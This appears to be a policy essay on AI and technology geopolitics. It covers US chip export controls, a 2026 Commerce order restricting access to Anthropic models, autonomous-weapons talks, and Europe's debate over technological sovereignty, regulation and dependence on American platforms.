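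In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse export licences for the H200 and similar chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review instead. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing by a third party in the United States and proof that American buyers have enough supply.

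Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted that BIS tightened the controls again in November, just as Trump was preparing for talks with Xi. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips by renting time in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the new rule, in force since 19 November. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Data centres that already exceed this limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

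In *Nvidia*, a comment for National Review, Stuttaford (2026) called the tightening "good (and overdue)" news. But the tightening also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and excludes qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. This is a strong example of what Gómez de Ágreda describes, a measure against China that also affects third countries and spares American firms.

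### The order against Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their advanced models up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported that the ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

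According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models shared them. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Commerce Department relaxed the controls at the end of the month and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide.

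Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence. It had often sent such letters to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a provision that covers military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the ban to all foreigners.

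Commerce also had to treat a conversation with a model as an export. Under its regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export only if somebody "releases" the technology. A user of Fable sends questions and gets answers but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce's best reply would be that a rival can distill the model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the regulations don't treat handing over a finished program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program.

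The order is a poor example of regulationfare, even though a government used a trade rule to withdraw a technology from the whole world. Anthropic did not offer its models in China, so nearly all the foreigners who lost access lived in friendly or neutral countries, and the order did little to weaken China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could help Chinese rivals win. The order may have been a clumsy safety measure or, as some observers suspected after the February dispute, a way to punish a company the administration disliked. If it was a punishment, the closest parallel would be the treatment of Jack Ma.

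The case does support what Gómez de Ágreda says about convergence and unpredictable rule by decree. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that Washington has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent framework for using it. Later events also support this. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August without publishing it, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

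### Rules for everyone

Governments that use rules against each other will find it harder to agree on common ones. Gómez de Ágreda writes that states have denounced or failed to renew practically all the non-proliferation treaties. This is too sweeping, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but it is closer to the truth for treaties limiting American and Russian arsenals. The last of those, New START, expired in February 2026. He also noted that Poland, Finland and the Baltic states planned to leave the convention against landmines, and all five have since done so.

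His main example is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In 2019 the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. He blames the international climate for the failure to turn the principles into a treaty. Another cause is the convention's consensus rule, which lets a single government block the rest.

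He never expected a ban on autonomous weapons. In his 2020 interview with the Fundación Pablo VI, he said that more than 130 autonomous systems were already in operation, many of them for missile defence, and that limits on use were the realistic aim. He recalled that the Church had tried to ban the crossbow in the twelfth century, without result, and said that every weapon ever developed had ended up in use. Blinding laser weapons are a good counterexample, since members of the same UN convention banned them in 1995, before any army had used them widely. But his scepticism still seems sound, because those lasers had little military value, while autonomy is useful in almost any weapon.

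The UN group that he described in 2020 as stuck on definitions has since made slow progress. Its current mandate is to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. Even if the group agrees on those elements, governments would still have to negotiate a treaty. In the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 166 states voted for further talks in December 2024 and three voted against.

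In the meantime governments turn to what Gómez de Ágreda calls minilateralism, agreements among a few states on one narrow aim. These let a great power work with smaller partners without settling every other issue between them, and let middle powers join forces against a single threat. In the defence ministry chapter he is fairly positive about looking outside the UN, and mentions that Japan was among the first to join an American initiative on the military use of AI. By 2025 he worries that such groups become tribal and make global agreement less likely. The chip controls support this concern. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands brought their limits on chipmaking equipment closer to Washington's. The three countries could do this without China, the target of the controls, because their companies make most of the advanced machines.

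## Europe's dependence and the case for technological sovereignty

Torreblanca (2026), a political scientist at the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *Power, Geopolitics, Sovereignty and Technology* that outsiders can cancel even the few technological advantages Europe has. He cites the Dutch government's decision to restrict ASML's sales to China under American pressure, and he wants Europe to build digital sovereignty. Gómez de Ágreda shares his worry but describes it in different terms.

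### Sovereignty, autonomy and self-sufficiency

Technological sovereignty means freedom from coercion by the suppliers of critical technologies. It is narrower than strategic autonomy, which is the ability to act alone in security, the economy and foreign policy when necessary. Both are easier to achieve than self-sufficiency, which means producing everything at home.

*Soberanía tecnológica, autonomía estratégica... ¿control político?* (Villarino Marzo and González de León, 2025) quotes a definition of technological sovereignty from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute. Under this definition, a state may either develop the technologies it considers critical or secure them from elsewhere, as long as the dependence isn't one-sided. A country that buys all its chips abroad can therefore still be sovereign if it has several suppliers and could drop any of them.

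European leaders first used the term "strategic autonomy" in their joint conclusions in 2013, in a discussion of defence. The Commission later extended it to foreign policy and, after the pandemic, to trade. Gonzalo León, who wrote the 2025 report on AI in war with Gómez de Ágreda, treats technological sovereignty as an "enabler" of strategic autonomy. He says a country could in theory buy everything abroad and still be autonomous, but only if markets stayed open indefinitely and it could always pay. Torreblanca considers digital sovereignty a precondition of autonomy. However, Robles Carrillo (2023), in *La articulación de la soberanía digital*, calls digital sovereignty a contested category, and Villarino Marzo and González de León say the EU has no sovereignty.

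In his 2025 article, Gómez de Ágreda considers "absolute autonomy" in building and maintaining digital technology virtually impossible, and certainly too expensive, because dependence extends from raw materials to patents. He mentions European strategic autonomy only once, as a concern of Enrico Letta's, and does not mention technological sovereignty. He therefore rules out self-sufficiency, but not strategic autonomy or technological sovereignty. In his 2020 interview with the Fundación Pablo VI, he said that Spain's cyber specialists were developing their own capabilities to be "reasonably autonomous", which is close to sovereignty in the sense used here.

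### From a source of rules to a question of strength

In that interview he called Europe's position "marginal". Europe, he said, supplied talent to other countries' industries and rules to the whole world, but outside powers had "cannibalised" its own industry. He told the Fundación Pablo VI that Europe could contribute a great deal if it was united, but was only a market for others to exploit if it was divided.

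By 2025 Gómez de Ágreda was less confident that Europe's rules could survive its industrial weakness. He now writes that Europe's ability to defend and spread its values depends on its strength, which no longer comes from a "bottomless well" of prestige. In his view, Europe can keep those values in force, let alone export them, only if it survives and grows. He expects this to take real sacrifices but doesn't say who will make them.

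The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is a good test of this claim. Torreblanca recalls that it became a worldwide "gold standard", and that American companies obeyed stricter rules in Europe than at home even though Europe had no big platforms of its own. The law did rest on strength, which came from a market of about 450 million fairly rich consumers. Europe still has that market, but using it has become riskier because the American government now threatens to retaliate. In February 2025 President Trump ordered his commerce and treasury secretaries to respond to European "extortion", meaning the EU's laws on digital services and markets.

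### The double loss

Gómez de Ágreda's main argument about Europe starts from a clash between its laws and the American business model. The Digital Services Act deals with illegal content and risks to public debate, and the Digital Markets Act covers gatekeepers. He thinks the changes these laws require are incompatible with how the big companies now operate, and he infers from those companies' success that the laws hold back growth.

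Europe might decide that this trade-off is worth accepting. If the United States were its only competitor, the two could in principle agree to slow down together. But China is growing fast under its own model and would not be part of the agreement. Gómez de Ágreda calls this a "three-body problem", after the problem in physics of predicting how three objects move when each pulls on the others, for which there is no general formula.

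A cautious Europe first loses competitiveness, because others develop their systems faster under looser rules. Those systems later become better than anything Europe has, so Europe has to adopt them in its companies and public services, along with their designers' values.

The weakest premise is that regulation caused Europe's lag in AI. Villarino Marzo and González de León cite Stanford's count of notable AI models in 2024, which was 40 for the United States, 15 for China and three for Europe. They also report that EU startups received about 5 percent of the world's venture capital for AI in 2019 and 2020. The EU didn't adopt its AI Act until 2024, so the Act can't explain the earlier shortage of money and hardly explains the shortage of models.

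The gap in platforms is older still. American firms pulled ahead, and Europe failed to produce its own Google, while Europe's main law for online services was a directive from 2000 that mostly spares platforms from liability for what their users post. *La construcción del dilema entre innovación-regulación* (Bouza García, 2025) describes how Google and Amazon later lobbied to keep the directive's principles.

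The Digital Markets Act is a poor example of a law that holds back European firms. By mid-2025 the Commission had named seven gatekeepers: five American companies, one Chinese company, and Booking, which runs its site from Amsterdam but has an American parent. Gómez de Ágreda argues more convincingly elsewhere in the article that a mass of rules favours large companies, which can afford to manage them, over the small ones more typical of Europe. This argument applies to the GDPR and perhaps the AI Act.

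Bouza García, a political scientist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, rejects the choice between innovation and regulation, which he sees as a story that big technology companies tell to shape the rules. These companies usually cooperate early, ask for flexible rules and help write the details rather than oppose regulation outright. Almost a thousand participants joined the launch of the EU's code of practice for AI models, and several later complained that the drafting had favoured the powerful.

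His evidence comes from submissions to EU consultations on disinformation and digital services. He counts 19 statements that are optimistic about technology's ability to solve disinformation and 11 that are critical. This shows whose ideas gain support in Brussels, but it doesn't measure regulation's effect on innovation, and an argument that suits Google may still be true. Article 19, which campaigns for free expression, also warned that the new rules could limit innovation. Gómez de Ágreda would accept part of the criticism, since he says himself that American pressure on Europe mainly serves large corporations.

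The argument's account of China also needs some revision. Gómez de Ágreda describes a third competitor free of Europe's restrictions, but he also admires some of China's own strict rules. These rules serve the Party more than the individual, so they may hinder companies less where it matters. Still, they suggest that strict rules and fast growth can go together. One rival that refuses to slow down is also enough to create the trap, so a third player isn't necessary. China's main effect may be on Washington, which can always say that an American slowdown would help Beijing.

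The last premise, that imported systems bring foreign values, is plausible for a chatbot or a search engine but much less so for a chip. Foreign companies must also obey European law when they sell in Europe. Europe would therefore lose its values this way only if it could no longer enforce those laws against suppliers it depends on. Dropping its rules to avoid that loss would mean giving up the values sooner.

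### Whether Europe can still enforce its laws

The longest-running test concerns personal data. After complaints by Max Schrems, the Court of Justice struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States, Safe Harbour from 2000 and Privacy Shield from 2016. Gómez de Ágreda finds it unsettling that a private citizen brought them down, rather than the institutions responsible for protecting Europeans. He blames their collapse on repeated American breaches. The Court was more concerned that American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection and no effective way to go to court, problems that better behaviour by the companies would not have fixed.

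After the second ruling, many companies relied on standard contractual clauses, model contracts that the court left valid subject to case-by-case checks. A third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, followed in 2023. Gómez de Ágreda doubted that it would restore trust soon. In September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld it against a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe. He appealed the next month to the Court of Justice, which had struck down the first two agreements.

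The Commission has also kept enforcing its platform laws, though gently. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or nearly $40 billion for Apple. In December it fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed that law, from entering the country.

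Gómez de Ágreda mistakenly writes that American pressure delayed the AI Act, which he says should have taken effect in early May 2025. The Act had been in force since August 2024. The Commission missed a different deadline in May, for the code of practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show that their general-purpose models comply with the Act. The headline of the El País article he cites refers to the code. The Commission published the code in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect on schedule.

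A real delay came afterwards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
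| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

This fits his view that Brussels is giving way to Washington, but Brussels was also under other pressure. The technical standards were late, and dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French AI firm Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

Gómez de Ágreda considers Europe's negotiating position very weak, because Europe has no alternative to American or Chinese models and any dispute could interrupt a service it needs. Such interruptions have already happened. Torreblanca describes how American sanctions on the International Criminal Court led Microsoft to withdraw email services from the court's prosecutor, though Microsoft says it never suspended services to the court itself. Europeans were also among those who lost access to Anthropic's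 newest models in June 2026.

Torreblanca agrees that Europe is vulnerable, more so to the United States than to China, but draws a different lesson. He regards enforcing digital law as one of Europe's few real instruments of power, and thinks concessions would invite more pressure by showing that threats work. Europe could also retaliate, because the United States sells Europe more digital services than it buys in return. *Defendendo a democracia e a soberania na União Europeia*, a journal version of the same argument, places Brazil, India and Japan in a similar position.

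His advice that Europe stand up to Washington now is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "precondition", under which Europe could not act autonomously until it had digital sovereignty. He says that will take years. It makes more sense to treat autonomy and digital sovereignty as matters of degree. Europe can fine X today, but it would have to think much harder before taking a step that might end its access to American cloud services.

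### Letta, Draghi and the remedies

Gómez de Ágreda takes most of his remedies from two 2024 reports by former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta's on the single market and Mario Draghi's on competitiveness. He cites Draghi's figures of about 100 laws on technology companies and as many as 270 regulators. Setting up a subsidiary, managing patents and assembling large datasets are harder in Europe than they need to be. Draghi also warned that Europe will be "forced to choose" among its ambitions if it cannot become more productive. Gómez de Ágreda omits this condition and says that Draghi urged Europe to choose between protecting its citizens and growing.

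Gómez de Ágreda writes that Europe also has about a hundred telecom operators, against three in the United States and four or five in China. The comparison depends on what one counts. Draghi found 34 groups running mobile networks in the EU, still far more than the three in the United States. Villarino Marzo and González de León add that mid-band 5G, which suits cities well, covers about 45 percent of Europe and 90 percent of North America. Merging phone companies would not give Europe an AI model, and although bigger operators might invest more, they might also charge more, as American ones do.

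Gómez de Ágreda wants deeper political integration, mergers among telecom companies, a single European regulator and simpler rules that keep the spirit of the present ones. He would also keep the alliance with the United States, because "the Atlantic will always be narrower than the Pacific" and Europe's values are closer to America's than to anyone else's. But he warns that both sides must make the effort, or they will lose trust faster than they can rebuild it. He notes that nearly everyone praises the two reports and agrees that they will be hard to carry out. In September 2025 the European Policy Innovation Council, a Brussels think tank, found that the EU had fully implemented only about 11 percent of Draghi's recommendations.

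The Commission's main answer came on 3 June 2026. Comisión Europea's *La Comisión propone un paquete de soberanía tecnológica* (2026) presents two proposed laws:

- **Chips Act 2.0** would speed up permits for factories, support investment in advanced chips for AI and bring European chipmakers closer to customers such as data centres.
- **The Cloud and AI Development Act** aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It would also create a single EU method for judging how sovereign a cloud or AI service is.

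The two laws come with a strategy for open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. The European Parliament and the member states must still negotiate both laws. The package is meant to achieve sovereignty rather than self-sufficiency, since the European Commission promises to keep most of the market open to like-minded partners.

The first Chips Act gives some reason for caution. The EU wanted to raise its share of the world chip market from 10 percent in 2022 to 20 percent by 2030, but its auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission forecast a share of 11.7 percent. New data centres may not help much either if American companies fill them with American chips. Villarino Marzo and González de León cite figures showing that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 63 percent of the world cloud market at the end of 2024. The method for judging sovereignty could therefore matter more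 than the extra capacity, because a hospital could use it to check whether a foreign government can cut off its cloud provider.

Villarino Marzo and González de León, both of the Spanish consultancy Vinces, worry about what governments do in the name of sovereignty. Their examples come largely from Spain, which decided in 2023 to buy 10 percent of the telecom operator Telefónica for more than €2 billion. The next year it blocked a Hungarian bid for Talgo, a high-speed train maker, citing national security risks. The government was concerned about the bidders' links with Russia, so the veto may have been sensible. But it had little to do with Europe's dependence on American software, and a definition of sovereignty broad enough to include trains lets ministers justify almost any intervention.

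They accept the goal of sovereignty but want it to be "open", with heavy investment at home, cooperation abroad and political control only over truly strategic assets. Gómez de Ágreda sees a similar danger, since he writes that geopolitical tension favours "war" economies and state control over decisions and data. But he doesn't say how to decide when there is too much control, and a single European regulator would have a lot of it.

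### Temporary leads and growing dependence

Gómez de Ágreda's account of Europe's weak position is hard to reconcile with his view that no technological lead lasts. He writes that time favours the American companies, which use every delay to gather more data and improve their products, while Europe grows more dependent on them. If data lets a leader widen its lead over Europe, it should also let that leader widen its lead over China.

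Europe's position differs from China's partly because Europe is a customer and China is a rival. Europe would remain dependent on whichever company was ahead, even if the lead passed from an American company to a Chinese one and back again. China can compete for the next lead because its own platforms supply it with data, while most European data of this kind goes to foreign companies.

Gómez de Ágreda's explanation is still doubtful for AI. User data matters a lot to search engines and advertising businesses, but language models learn mostly from text that many companies can collect, and DeepSeek nearly caught up without American users' data. Dependence on AI may come more from the difficulty of switching suppliers. A company that has built its records and staff training around one supplier's system will hesitate to leave, even when a rival's model is just as good.

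Europe's overall dependence barely changed between 2010 and 2023, according to the new edition of the University of Bonn's index. Europe lost ground mainly because China's dependence fell sharply over the same period. The figures end just as companies were starting to adopt generative AI, and the next ones could show greater European dependence.

If technological leads are temporary, Europe's best chance to gain one is in the next generation of technology, before customers have settled on a supplier. Gómez de Ágreda doesn't draw this conclusion, but it would affect how Europe spends its money. Copying today's American cloud services could take a decade, and EuroStack, an industry plan for European digital infrastructure, would cost up to €300 billion over ten years. Europe needs some of that infrastructure in case its access to American services is cut off, but it is unlikely to gain a lead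 by building it.
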